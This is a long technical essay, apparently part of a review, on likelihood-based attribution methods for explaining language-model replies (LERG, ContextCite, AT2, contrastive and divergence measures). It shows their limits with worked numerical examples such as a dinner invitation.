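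Trinh and colleagues regard this as a failure of the methods, since the passage is just as relevant to the answer as before. But the passage made no difference to the model's reply, so a low score is correct if the question is what led the model to that reply. A reader checking whether the reply is true still needs the supporting passages, including those that score low.

### Later work on the model's own text

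ContextCite has to score the reply at least 32 times for every explanation. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, replaced most of this work with a method called AT2. A language model has many attention heads, each with its own set of attention weights. Averaging over all of them gives unreliable explanations, so AT2 learns how much to trust each one:

`score of source s = sum over heads h of θ_h × (attention that head h pays to s while writing the reply)`

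To learn the coefficients θ_h, the researchers removed random parts of 2,000 training examples, 32 times each, and adjusted the coefficients until the scores predicted how the replies' probabilities changed. This takes about as much computation as 64,000 forward passes. Each new explanation then takes less than half the time of one forward pass. After about 2,000 explanations, AT2 has used less computation in total than ContextCite run with 32 passes per explanation.

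AT2 did about as well as ContextCite did with many removals, on two models and four datasets. Training AT2 on general instructions instead of examples from the task worked about as well. AT2 learns to predict changes in the probability of the model's own replies, which is also what ContextCite estimates.

Researchers still use ContextCite itself. *Tokengeist* (2026) applies it to long conversations in which a model works as an agent. ContextCite needs 64 forward passes per explanation, while attention needs one. On one benchmark, ContextCite identified the links between parts of the conversation more accurately than attention did for two of the four models.

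In *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025) explained both a model's answer to a multiple-choice question and the model's own explanation of that answer. In each case, they attributed the log probability of the whole text to the words of the question. They did this for more than 85,000 answers and 428,000 explanations from two Llama models.

If the model's explanation reflected what led to its answer, the two rankings of the words should agree. For Llama-3.1-8B on one dataset of commonsense questions, the average rank correlation was 0.18 with LIME and 0.42 with a gradient method. Some of the disagreement is probably noise in the attributions, and an explanation naturally draws on more of the question than a short answer does. But the correlation also varied a lot between explanations of the same answer. With LIME, it averaged 0.05 for the worst of five and 0.32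 for the best. Two texts by the same model about the same question can therefore depend on different words, so it is unsurprising that a human reply and a model's reply do too.

### When a human reference is the right choice

An analyst should sometimes score a text that the model didn't write, for example to find out why a good reply is unlikely. Suppose a user writes, "I've lost my bank card in Rome. What's the weather like there?" and the model talks only about the weather. An explanation of the model's reply will credit the word "weather", which is accurate but not very helpful. Scoring "Call your bank and block the card" can show what made the better reply unlikely. If deleting the question about the weather raises that reply's probability from 0.0002 to 0.02, the certainty change is −4.6, which shows that the question was making the reply much less likely.

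An analyst can also explain the difference between two replies' log-probabilities, log P(good reply|x) − log P(own reply|x). With LERG_S, each word's score for this difference is its score for the good reply minus its score for the model's own reply, as long as both use the same perturbed inputs. In the skiing example, deleting one word at a time gives "skiing" 7.0 − 0.1 = 6.9 and "cooking" 0.3 − 5.0 = −4.7. "Skiing" raises the probability of the question about the slope relative to the question about food, and "cooking" lowers it.

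Aswal and Hudelot used such a contrast to diagnose wrong answers. Their model had to answer logic puzzles by following a chain of facts, with irrelevant facts mixed in. They compared the sentence that gives the right answer with the same sentence ending in the wrong one. The facts on the correct chain received 15 percentage points more of the credit than expected by chance when the model was right, and 14 points more when it was wrong. Relying on irrelevant facts therefore doesn't seem to cause the model's errors. Explaining only the model's wrong answers could not have shown how much support the right ones received.

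The human reply is also good for comparing models. If each model is scored on its own reply, the explanations differ partly because the replies do. With a human reply, every model is scored on the same text. This let Sankar and colleagues compare how two kinds of network use dialogue history, and let Kang and colleagues compare models before and after instruction tuning.

A fixed text is also useful for checking a sentence that a model must or must not produce. A developer may want a medical chatbot to write "Call an ambulance now" when a user describes a heart attack, and can measure which words in the user's message raise or lower the probability of that sentence. For a forbidden sentence, scoring finds risks that sampling would miss. An output with a probability of one in a million would appear about once in a million samples, but scoring it takes one forward pass. The result applies only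 to that exact wording, and the model may well express the same thing in another way.

In these cases, the reference can be any text that the analyst has a reason to care about in particular, even if it didn't come from a dataset or a person. The fact that someone happened to give a reply is a weak reason when many other replies would have been as good.

### Models that reason before replying

Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they reply, which makes the reference likelihood much harder to calculate. If z is a reasoning trace, meaning one complete text of such reasoning, the probability of a reply is

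`P(y|x) = sum over z of P(z|x) × P(y|x, z)`

The sum covers every trace the model could write. *Latent Veracity Inference for Identifying Errors in Stepwise Reasoning* (2025) uses separate symbols for this probability and the one obtained by scoring y directly after x. Direct scoring is as easy as before, but it describes a model that skips its reasoning, and people don't use the model that way.

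Researchers can't add up all the traces, so they sample some and average the reply's probability over them. Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues point out in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) that the logarithm of this estimate is, on average, lower than the logarithm of the true probability. Suppose a model writes one of two traces with equal probability, and the reply has a probability of 0.2 after the first and 0.0002 after the second. The reply's true probability is 0.1001, which has a logarithm of −2.3. An analyst who samples a single trace gets either −1.6 or −8.5, for an average of −5.1.

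The error can be large. Kwiatkowski and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter model Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct to reason about mathematics problems, rewarding it for correct answers. On one dataset, the average log probability per token of the correct answer was −3.55 (a perplexity of about 35) with one reasoning trace and −2.38 (about 11) with 32.

For LERG, each perturbed input would need its own traces, because deleting a word from the message can change the reasoning. With 1,000 perturbed inputs, 32 traces each and about 450 tokens per trace (the average length for this model), explaining one reply would require generating roughly 14 million tokens. Sampling the traces would also bring back the randomness that scoring a fixed reply was meant to avoid.

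Holding one trace fixed takes much less compute, but hides most of the message's influence. If the reasoning already contains "the user has lost her passport", deleting "passport" from the message will hardly change the reply's probability. This is the problem of "chien" and "noir" on a larger scale. AT2 handles part of it by giving credit to sentences of the reasoning, which is called thought attribution, and it worked about as well there as on supporting text. To reach the message, the credit has to be traced back through the reasoning, as in the attribution graphs of Walker and Ewetz.

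Several recent training methods score a reference answer after the model's own reasoning, in order to reward good reasoning on questions where no program can check the answer. *RLPR* (2025) has the model write its reasoning and an answer, replaces that answer with the reference answer, and averages the probabilities of the reference answer's tokens. RLPR then subtracts the score that the reference answer gets without the reasoning, according to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026). This is a kind of certainty change in which the deleted part is the whole reasoning trace. *GeneralThinker* (2026) measures how well the reasoning supports the correct answer by the log probability of that answer after the reasoning.

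Kwiatkowski and colleagues compared several such rewards, and their results show that the reference likelihood can differ greatly from the quality of a model's answers. On the same mathematics dataset, the model rewarded for correct answers solved 38% of the problems, while a version that had learned to predict the reference answers without reasoning solved 12%. Yet the reference answers had a perplexity of about 11 for the first model, even with 32 traces, and 2.1 for the second. When the first model was wrong, it gave the correct answer almost no probability, which raises perplexity sharply because perplexity is computed from log probabilities. An analyst who compared the two models by their certainty in LERG's sense would therefore prefer the one that solved far fewer problems.

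For long reference texts, such as proofs and answers to general instructions, reasoning didn't help. When the researchers rewarded models for the log probability of these texts, the reasoning traces shrank, in one case from 474 tokens to 9, and the models predicted the texts about as well as models that had never reasoned. Kwiatkowski and colleagues have no complete explanation. They suggest that a model may be able to do the necessary computation internally while writing a long answer, and they note that another group saw gains from reasoning after much longer training. A human reply in a conversation is usually short, but like these texts, it has many acceptable alternatives, and a model can't work out by reasoning which one a particular person happened to choose.

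## What one reply cannot show about the other possible replies

A score describes only one reply in the output distribution, whether a human or the model wrote that reply. The probabilities of all possible replies sum to 1, so when one reply becomes less likely, others must become more likely, but LERG doesn't measure which ones.

Suppose someone sends a dialogue model the message "Would you kindly join us for a free dinner?" These are invented probabilities for its replies, with A as the reference reply:

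| Reply | Full message | Without "kindly" | Without "free" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: "I am delighted to come" | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| B: "I am happy to come" | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.02 |
| C: "I am afraid I can't come" | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.68 |
| D: anything else, such as "Which evening?" | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Accepting (A and B together) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.22 |

Without "kindly", the model accepts just as often as before but is more likely to write "happy" than "delighted". A becomes four times less likely, so the certainty change for "kindly" is ln 4, or 1.39. Without "free", the model declines about three times as often as it accepts, but the probability of A stays at 0.20, so the certainty change for "free" is 0. An analyst who sees only these two scores will conclude that "kindly" matters and "free" doesn't, because neither score shows how often the model accepts or declines.

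### Changes of meaning and changes of wording

The probability of A is the probability of accepting at all, multiplied by the share of acceptances that use A's exact wording. The certainty change therefore splits into two parts:

`log [ P(A|x) / P(A|x′) ] = log [ P(accept|x) / P(accept|x′) ] + log [ P(A|accept, x) / P(A|accept, x′) ]`

The first part measures a change of meaning and the second a change of wording. For "kindly" they are 0 and 1.39, so the whole score comes from wording. For "free" they are 0.82 and −0.82. Deleting "free" makes acceptance less likely but raises A's share of the remaining acceptances from 40% to 91%, and the two effects cancel exactly. Exact cancellation would be rare in practice, but partial cancellation is enough to push an important word down the ranking.

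LERG gives only the sum of the two parts, so very different changes can get the same score. In each row of the next table, deleting a word lowers A from 0.20 to 0.05:

| What happens to the other replies | B | C | D | Accepting | Meaning part | Wording part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B gains what A loses | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0 | 1.39 |
| C gains what A loses | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 1.03 |
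| B falls fourfold as well, and C gains | 0.075 | 0.775 | 0.10 | 0.125 | 1.39 | 0 |

The first and last rows both have a score of 1.39, but in the first row the deleted word made only the word "delighted" more likely, while in the last it made acceptance more likely, whatever the wording.

LERG's separate scores for each reply token don't help here. A, B and C all begin with "I am", and the probability of that beginning is 0.90 in every row. The entire score of 1.39 is therefore assigned to "delighted", whether probability has moved to "happy" or to "afraid". LERG doesn't use the probabilities of "happy" and "afraid" at that position. Averaging over many perturbed inputs, as LERG_S does, doesn't help either, because every difference in the average concerns only A.

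### What a change in a very improbable reply rules out

In the example, the fall in A at least shows that the other replies gained 0.15 between them. In general, if the reference reply goes from probability p to p′, the total for all other replies must go from 1 − p to 1 − p′. The certainty change puts no other constraint on them. This constraint is strong for a likely reply and almost empty for an unlikely one, as three thousandfold drops show:

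| Reference reply, before and after | Certainty change | Total for all other replies, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 → 0.00095 | 6.9 | 0.05 → 0.99905 |
| 0.20 → 0.0002 | 6.9 | 0.80 → 0.9998 |
| 1.2 × 10^−11 → 1.2 × 10^−14 | 6.9 | above 0.99999999998 both times |

In the first row, the model's behaviour must have changed, because it almost always gave the reference reply before the deletion and almost never does afterwards. The last row uses the probability of a ten-token reply at the perplexity that Tuan and colleagues report, so the other replies together need to gain only about one part in 83 billion of the probability. The same score of 6.9 is possible whether the model accepts the invitation half the time before and after the deletion or goes from always accepting to always declining. A thousandfold rise would be just as uninformative, because the reply's probability would still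 be only about one in 83 million.

The probability of one reply does not logically determine the probabilities of the others. In practice, though, one network computes them all, so replies with similar meanings probably tend to become more or less likely together, and a change in one reply's probability is some evidence about the others like it. The strength of this evidence depends on how often, in real models, the probability of a particular wording changes separately from the probability of its meaning.

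The same doubt applies when the score barely changes. Zhou, Jandaghi and colleagues found that gibberish hardly changed the probability of the human reply, but the models' other replies may still have changed. Their average over many conversations is better evidence than a single unchanged score, because any large shifts in the other replies would have had to leave the probability of the human reply nearly unchanged in many conversations.

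### Surface form competition

Researchers first studied the problem of wording in multiple-choice tests. In *Surface Form Competition*, Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) pointed out that different wordings of the same answer share a limited amount of probability. They called this surface form competition. Asked for the most populous nation in North America, the language model GPT-3 gives "USA" a higher probability than "Canada". If that option is written "U.S. of A." instead, "Canada" gets the higher probability, although the right answer still means the same thing.

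Their remedy was to divide the probability of each answer by its probability after a short, nearly empty prompt:

`score(y) = P(y|x) / P(y|x_domain)`

For a question about why a bar closed, x_domain is just the word "because". A rare wording is improbable after both the full question and x_domain, so comparing the two probabilities largely cancels the effect of its rarity. With the largest GPT-3 model, this comparison raised accuracy from 33% to 58% on the science questions of OpenBookQA, but lowered it from 74% to 63% on another science test, ARC-Easy.

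The logarithm of this score is a certainty change, with the nearly empty prompt as the perturbed input, so LERG is already partly protected against surface form competition. If "I am delighted to come" always made up 40% of acceptances, its certainty change would equal that of accepting in general. Surface form competition remains a problem when deleting a word changes the 40%, as deleting "kindly" does.

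Parts of an input can affect wording much more than they affect the choice of answer. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, tested six models on multiple-choice questions and measured the effects of the question and the list of answers separately. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, adding the list raised the total probability of the listed answers from 0% to 67% on average, but accuracy by only 6 points. Adding the question raised the total probability by 3 points and accuracy by 12. An attribution based on this total probability would therefore give most of the credit to the list, although the question improved accuracy more.

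Wiegreffe and colleagues also worked out when surface form competition can't change a model's prediction. If the listed answers have a total probability of T, all their unlisted wordings together have at most 1 − T. If "whirlpool bath" has 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35, "whirlpool bath" would still be more probable even if the remaining 0.10 all belonged to synonyms of "puddle". For instruction-tuned models that saw the list of answers and two worked examples, unlisted wordings could have changed at most 5% of predictions.

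The same bound is of little use in dialogue. It limits the combined probability of other wordings of reply A to at most 0.80, but the actual figure is 0.30. For a ten-token reply with a probability of one in 83 billion, the bound is practically 1. An analyst also can't show the model a list of permitted replies, because that would change the message to be explained. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) uses consistent formatting to limit the problem. This can remove variants in spacing or capitals, but not variants in word choice, such as "delighted" and "happy".

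### Evidence from recent models

Wording still affects scores in models newer than those Wiegreffe and colleagues tested. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (Janeiro, Videau and colleagues, 2026) compares two English models, one trained on a set of web texts and the other on the same texts after machine translation into Spanish and back. The two models saw the same facts in different words. When the researchers scored each answer in its original wording, the model trained on the original texts did better by 2.3 points on ARC-Easy and by 4.4 points on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right continuation of a passage. When they scored each answer in up to six wordings and kept the highest probability, the gap shrank to 0.1 points on ARC-Easy, and the model trained on the translated texts led by 1.3 points on HellaSwag.

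In another test, they replaced only the correct answer with its most probable paraphrase. Accuracy rose by about 8 points for a model with 1 billion parameters and by about 14 for models with 3 and 8 billion, according to the detailed results (the paper's summary gives 5 to 8). Replacing only the wrong answers lowered accuracy by 12 or 13 points. These figures overstate the effect of wording, because an answer represented by the best of several versions has an advantage over one with a single version. When every answer got its best version, the smallest English model's accuracy on ARC-Easy hardly changed, from 72.3% to 70.5%. Still, the swings show that the difference in probability between two wordings of one answer often outweighs the difference between a right and a wrong answer. Janeiro and colleagues found similar effects in models with 70 and 120 billion parameters.

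None of these experiments involved attribution, but Rezaee and colleagues describe the weakness directly in that field, in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*. They call one method in their comparison, a sentence-level LIME that re-scores a fixed sentence of the model's response, "inherently vulnerable to paraphrasing". If deleting a sentence leads the model to express the same idea in other words, the log probability of the original response sentence falls sharply, and the method treats the deleted sentence as important. LERG also re-scores a fixed reply, so the criticism applies to it too.

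Their results suggest that this weakness doesn't always make attributions worse. They had a model write short biographies from lists of facts, and used each attribution method to select the facts behind one sentence. The model then wrote new biographies, some from only the selected facts and some from only the others, and they used a smaller model to check whether these still implied the original sentence. With a good selection, the first group should imply it and the second should not, so a larger difference between the groups is better. For Llama-3.1-8B, the difference was 0.149 for the LIME version that uses log probabilities, which is open to the paraphrase problem, and 0.131 for one that compares newly generated text with the original.

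The problem is probably worse in conversation than in biographies, because an acceptance or an apology can be worded in hundreds of ways, while biographies consist largely of names and dates, which have few paraphrases. No experiment has measured how much of a LERG score typically comes from wording.

Separating meaning from wording would require deciding which replies mean the same thing. *Apples to Apples?* (2026) argues that paraphrases seldom have identical meanings and that there is no theoretical reason for a model to give them similar probabilities. "Delighted", for example, is warmer and more formal than "happy". Someone studying how politeness affects a chatbot's tone would want "kindly" in the prompt to get a high score if it shifted the reply from "happy" to "delighted". The split between meaning and wording therefore depends on what the analyst wants to know.

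### Several human replies to one message

An analyst can learn more by repeating the calculation for several replies. These are the certainty changes for the dinner invitation:

| Reference reply | Score for "kindly" | Score for "free" |
|---|---|---|
| A: "I am delighted to come" | 1.39 | 0 |
| B: "I am happy to come" | −0.41 | 2.71 |
| C: "I am afraid I can't come" | 0 | −0.53 |
| A and B, probabilities added first | 0 | 0.82 |

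The scores for "kindly" have opposite signs for the two acceptances, which suggests that the word affects the choice between them. The scores now also show that "free" favours accepting and counts against declining. Keeping the rows separate helps because averaging over A, B and C would partly cancel these opposite effects.

Adding the probabilities of A and B gives the change of meaning directly, but this works less well with real replies, which can differ in length. At a perplexity of 12.35, a five-token reply is almost 300,000 times as likely as a ten-token one. The sum of their probabilities would be practically the same as the probability of the shorter reply, so the two would have practically the same score.

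The data for such a study already exist, because Gupta and colleagues collected four extra replies per conversation for the test set of DailyDialog, the dataset that Tuan and colleagues used. Scoring all five replies would take about five times as many scoring runs as LERG and would not require generating any text. Yet no published study appears to have repeated an attribution over several human replies to the same message. In the nearest precedent, Admoni and colleagues compared several explanations of one answer, all written by the model. Word rankings for different human replies would probably vary as theirs did.

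Gupta and colleagues collected the replies to improve the automatic evaluation of dialogue models, which often measures how many words a model's reply shares with a human one. A good reply can score badly if it resembles a different human reply from the one used for comparison. The researchers therefore compared each model reply with the closest of the five human replies and checked the scores against human ratings. For METEOR, a common measure of word overlap, the rank correlation with the ratings rose from 0.11 with one human reply to 0.22 with five. For BLEU-2, which counts shared pairs of words, it rose from 0.03 to 0.21. These correlations are still weak, but a single human reply clearly did not represent the range of good replies well.

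In an attribution study, five replies would show whether a word's score holds beyond one reply, but not how the model distributes its probability. Five ten-token replies at the usual perplexity have a total probability of about 6 × 10^−11, so nearly all of the model's probability would remain unmeasured. Each worker also had to write four diverse replies to the same opening, so the extra replies aren't a natural sample of human conversation, and an unusual reply counts as much as one that most people would give.

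### What a local explanation promises

Tuan and colleagues define the task as explaining a model's response to a dialogue history "one at a time", and they present avoiding the diverse output space as an advantage of the method. They do not claim to describe the other replies. The scores in the dinner example are correct for the task as they define it. "Free" has no effect on the probability of "I am delighted to come", so its score should be 0. It would be a mistake to conclude from that score that the word makes no difference to how the model responds.

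*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), an overview of attribution methods, lists "What is the prediction?" as an unsolved difficulty with language models. The prediction could be, for example, the score of a single token, the probability of a whole text or the correctness of an answer. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* defines a token's score as its importance to one fixed response, and states that it makes no claim about the model's decision process.

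A text generator has a practically unlimited number of possible replies, so explaining the probability of one explains almost nothing about the others. People used to classifiers naturally expect more, because with only two labels, an explanation of one is also an explanation of the other. In Ribeiro and colleagues' example, a post belongs to either "Christianity" or "Atheism", so if deleting a word lowers the probability of one by 0.3, it must raise the other by 0.3. With three labels, an explanation of one is no longer guaranteed to explain the others.

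Tuan and colleagues' wording also encourages the broader reading. They introduce LERG as a way to "gain insights into the reasoning process of a generation model", and they intended the user study to gauge how trustworthy dialogue agents are. Whether someone should trust a chatbot depends on the replies it is likely to give. In the dinner invitation example, they would need to know that the model will usually decline once "free" is removed, and the score for reply A doesn't show this.

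## Measures that take other replies into account

In the dinner invitation example, the certainty change for reply A, "I am delighted to come", is 1.39 for "kindly" and 0 for "free", although only "free" affects how often the model accepts. Several measures take other replies into account, but each has a problem that LERG avoids by fixing a single reply.

### Comparing two replies

*Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) explains why a model predicts one token, the target, rather than another, the foil. In one example, GPT-2 continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Ordinary attribution methods often give the most credit to the last word, "from", which explains little more than why the next word ends in "-ing". Comparing "barking" with "crying" gives credit to "dog", and comparing it with "walking" gives credit to "stop".

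They adapted three existing methods in this way. The one that deletes words scores word i with

`[ q(target|x) − q(target|x without i) ] − [ q(foil|x) − q(foil|x without i) ]`

where q is the model's output for a token. If q is the log probability, this is the target's certainty change minus the foil's. Logits give exactly the same result, because a token's logit and its log probability differ by an amount that is the same for every token at that position, and this amount cancels. So for single tokens, a contrast removes the disagreement between these two scales.

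Yin and Neubig tested the explanations on pairs of sentences in which one word determines whether the sentence is grammatical. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", the word "teenagers" makes "themselves" right and "herself" wrong, so it should get a high score. For both GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, contrastive explanations generally identified such words better than ordinary ones, which didn't always beat random scores. The advantage mostly grew with the distance between the determining word and the word being predicted.

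Yin and Neubig also ran a user study of the kind that LERG lacks. Participants saw an input, two candidates for the next word and an explanation, and guessed which candidate the model had predicted. Contrastive explanations significantly improved their guesses. The explanations described the model's actual output, so they may have given away some answers, though Yin and Neubig consider this unlikely for word scores.

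The same contrast works for whole replies. Comparing A with C, "I am afraid I can't come", gives "free" some credit, because deleting the word makes C more likely. But "kindly" still ranks first, since neither A nor C shows that B, "I am happy to come", gained everything A lost. Other pairs give very different scores:

| Target and foil | Score for "kindly" | Score for "free" |
|---|---|---|
| A against C | 1.39 | 0.53 |
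| A against B | 1.79 | −2.71 |
| B against C | −0.41 | 3.24 |
| A and B together against C | 0 | 1.35 |

The last row shows why the model accepts rather than declines, but only because the example has just two acceptances to add up. With a real model, the analyst has to choose two replies instead of one, and the ranking depends on both choices. This is no problem when the alternative is obvious, as when a chatbot talks about the weather and ignores a lost bank card, but "Would you kindly join us for a free dinner?" has no obvious alternative reply.

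### Generating new replies and comparing the texts

An analyst can avoid choosing a foil by letting the model reply to each perturbed input and checking how the reply changes. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola did this in *A causal framework for explaining the predictions of black-box sequence-to-sequence models* (2017), four years before LERG. They perturbed the inputs with a variational autoencoder, a network that turns a sentence into a list of numbers and back. Changing the numbers slightly gives a sentence with a similar meaning and avoids fragments such as "How you today?"

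They ran the system on each new sentence. Then, for each word y_j of the original output, they fitted a logistic regression that predicts whether y_j appears in the new output:

`P(y_j appears) = σ(θ_1j z_1 + … + θ_Mj z_M), where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e^−u)`

As in LIME, z_i indicates whether word i is present. The weights θ_ij form the same kind of table as LERG's scores, and the regression also estimates how uncertain each weight is. The method needs only text, so Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola could apply it to a commercial translation service and to a human translator. They also tested it on a pronunciation dictionary, where the correct links between letters and sounds are known. The method's error rate was about ten percentage points higher than that of a specialised alignment program trained on the whole dictionary.

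Whether a word reappears is much less informative in dialogue than in translation. "Come" occurs in A, B and C, so its presence doesn't show whether the reply is an acceptance, and "delighted" disappears when the model merely uses "happy" instead.

Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, compare whole texts instead. Their framework, MExGen, uses what they call a scalarizer, a function that turns an output into a number. One scalarizer re-scores the model's original output under each perturbed input and takes the average log probability per token. This is LERG's quantity, divided by length and applied to the model's own text. The other scalarizers compare a newly generated text with the original:

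- The simplest takes the cosine similarity of the two texts' embeddings, which are vectors that represent their meaning.
- BERTScore matches the individual words of the two texts, using vectors that depend on context.
- BARTScore gives the new text to a second model and measures the log probability of the original text as its output. SUMM, from a widely used software library, is nearly identical.
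- An entailment model estimates the odds that one text implies the other.

If the text comparisons gave the same attributions as the log probability, an analyst could do without access to probabilities. Monteiro Paes and colleagues checked this for two models:

| | DistilBart, summarizing news articles (XSum) | Flan-T5-Large, answering questions about a paragraph (SQuAD) |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution method | A variant of LIME | A variant of the Shapley value |
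| Cosine similarity of SUMM's scores with the log-probability scores | about 0.61 | 0.78 |
| Closest to the log-probability ranking | BERTScore | BERTScore and SUMM equally |
| Rank correlation between BERTScore and SUMM | 0.75 | 0.83 |

The agreement is only moderate, and in both cases the log-probability attributions clearly differed from all the others. A cosine similarity of 0.61 is also weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because two lists of mostly positive scores can reach it without ranking the words alike. For DistilBart, SUMM used DistilBart itself as the second model. The two columns differ in model, task and attribution method, so we can't tell which of these explains the better agreement on questions.

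The researchers then removed the highest-scoring words and measured the effect on DistilBart in three ways, two of which compared newly generated text with the original. Attributions based on log probability did well on all three, and the researchers recommend them whenever probabilities are available. This result supports re-scoring a fixed text, since removing the words it identified also changed what the model generated. But the fixed text was the model's own, and a summary is more constrained than a conversational reply.

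In a survey of 88 machine learning practitioners, participants saw a summary by DistilBart with two sets of highlighted words in the article, one based on BERTScore, which compares texts, and one on log probability. They preferred the highlights based on BERTScore.

| | BERTScore | Log probability | Identical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better explains how the model wrote the summary (LIME variant) | 54.5% | 35.2% | 10.2% |
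| Better explains how the model wrote the summary (Shapley variant) | 60.2% | 34.1% | 5.7% |
| Preferred (LIME variant) | 62.5% | 29.5% | 8.0% |
| Preferred (Shapley variant) | 64.8% | 31.8% | 3.4% |

The automatic tests had shown no such advantage for BERTScore. Monteiro Paes and colleagues point out that the survey measures how people perceive an explanation. Participants could judge whether the highlighted words were relevant to the summary, but they could not check whether the model had used them. If a model relies on an odd word, an accurate explanation will look worse than one that highlights sensible keywords.

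Generating one new reply per perturbed input can also give the wrong answer. Suppose the model uses greedy decoding. Given the full invitation, the most likely token after "I am" is "afraid", so the reply declines. Without "kindly", the most likely token is "happy", so the reply accepts. Without "free", the reply still declines. Comparing these texts gives "kindly" a high score and "free" a score of zero, although removing "kindly" leaves the probability of accepting at 0.50 and removing "free" lowers it to 0.22. Re-scoring A also misses the effect of "free".

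Sampling only one reply for each input doesn't solve this. Two sampled replies to the unchanged invitation differ in meaning 58% of the time, counting everything in group D as one meaning. Deleting "free" raises this to only 61%.

### Comparing all replies at once

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Tuan and colleagues used in deriving LERG, can compare the whole output distribution before and after a deletion:

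`D = sum over replies y of P(y|x) × log[ P(y|x) / P(y|x′) ]`

The logarithm in this formula is the certainty change for reply y. The divergence is therefore the average certainty change over every reply the model could give, weighted by each reply's probability. For "kindly" it is 0.20 × 1.39 − 0.30 × 0.41 = 0.16, and for "free" it is 0.30 × 2.71 − 0.40 × 0.53 = 0.60. LERG uses only one term of this sum, without its weight.

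"Free" now ranks first, but "kindly" still scores above 0 for changing "happy" to "delighted". An analyst who cares only about meaning can total the probabilities separately for replies that accept, replies that decline and all other replies, then calculate the divergence from those totals. The scores are then 0 for "kindly" and 0.20 for "free". Subtracting these from the original scores leaves 0.16 for "kindly" and 0.40 for "free", which measure changes of wording within a meaning. Neither the meaning score nor the wording score can be negative, so the two kinds of change can't cancel each other as they do in the certainty change for "free".

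Because the divergence has no sign, a score of 0.20 doesn't show whether "free" made the model more or less likely to accept. The analyst has to look at the replies to find out. Someone also has to decide which replies mean the same thing, which isn't necessary when scoring one fixed reply.

The larger problem is that a real model has too many possible replies for anyone to calculate the sum. There are two ways to estimate it. The first, which requires token probabilities, is to sample replies to the full message, score each one again under the perturbed input, and average the certainty changes. The same replies can be reused for every perturbed input. But the certainty change varies a lot from reply to reply. For "kindly", the estimate from ten replies has a standard error of 0.20, larger than the true value of 0.16. With 100 replies, the standard error falls to 0.06.

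The other way is to sample replies to both messages and compare how often each one occurs. Chat replies rarely repeat word for word, so almost every reply in the first sample will be missing from the second, which makes the estimated divergence infinite. Grouping the replies by meaning avoids this, but sampling error remains. With 20 replies to each message, the estimated fall in acceptances after deleting "free" has a standard error of 0.15, about half the true fall of 0.28. Since a divergence can't be negative, chance differences between the samples make nearly every word look at least slightly important.

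### Testing whether the difference is real

Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, deal with chance differences by means of a statistical test. Their method, distribution-based perturbation analysis, works as follows:

1. It generates k replies to the original message and k to the altered one.
2. It measures the similarity of every pair of replies to the original message. These similarities, P_0, show how much the replies vary anyway.
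3. It measures the similarity of every reply to the original message with every reply to the altered one. These similarities are P_1.
4. It calculates the effect size T, which is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between P_0 and P_1, a symmetric relative of the Kullback–Leibler divergence with an upper limit.
5. It shuffles all the replies into two random groups B times, recalculates T each time, and counts how often the result is at least as large as the real one.

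`p = (1 + count) / (1 + B)`

A small p means random shuffling rarely produces a difference this large. The method needs only text from the model, plus an embedding model to measure similarity.

In one experiment, Rauba and colleagues put an instruction such as "Act as a doctor" before a healthcare question. None of the four medical roles changed GPT-4's replies significantly, and neither did "child" or "robot from the future". "Comedian" and "NeurIPS reviewer" (a referee for a machine learning conference) did, with effect sizes of 0.32 and 0.28. The medical roles had effect sizes between 0.20 and 0.25, so an effect size well above zero can be due to chance alone, and an analyst shouldn't rank words by effect size without checking the p-value.

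Further experiments showed that both p and the effect size depend on the embedding model, and that changes are harder to detect in longer prompts. Testing many words also raises the risk of false alarms. The simplest correction divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests. For a 20-word message, the threshold becomes 0.0025. Reaching it requires at least 400 shuffles for each word, and detecting the same effect requires more replies.

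Reducing the replies to pairwise similarities can hide a large change. Suppose the similarity measure records only whether two replies have the same meaning. Two replies to the full invitation then match 42% of the time, while a reply to the full invitation matches a reply to the version without "free" 39% of the time. P_0 and P_1 are almost the same, so the test would probably miss the fall in acceptances.

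The measure can miss even the largest possible change. If a model accepts half the time and declines otherwise, but always declines after a deletion, a reply from either P_0 or P_1 has a 50% chance of agreeing with an original reply. Embeddings give finer similarities than "same" or "different", which may reveal part of such a change. Comparing the new replies with one another would also help, because they would all agree.

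### Using the other tokens at each position

An analyst can also keep reply A fixed and learn something about other replies by comparing the whole next-token distributions at each position of A. This needs no further runs of the model, because scoring A already produces those distributions.

In the example, only the token after "I am" matters:

| Next token | Full message | Without "kindly" | Without "free" |
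|---|---|---|---|
| delighted | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| happy | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| afraid | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.76 |
| Divergence from the full message | | 0.17 | 0.67 |

"Free" ranks first even though A is still the reference reply. The divergences are close to the whole-reply values of 0.16 and 0.60 because 90% of the model's replies begin with "I am". In general, the divergence over whole replies equals the sum of the next-token divergences along a reply, averaged over replies sampled from the model.

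With one reply, the comparison covers only alternatives that share its beginning. It would show that "Sorry" had become more likely as a first word, but not whether the model went on to write "Sorry, I have plans" or "Sorry for the late answer, I'd love to come". A switch from "delighted" to "happy" also counts as a real change. Using a human reply makes coverage worse, because most of its beginnings are ones the model would rarely write.

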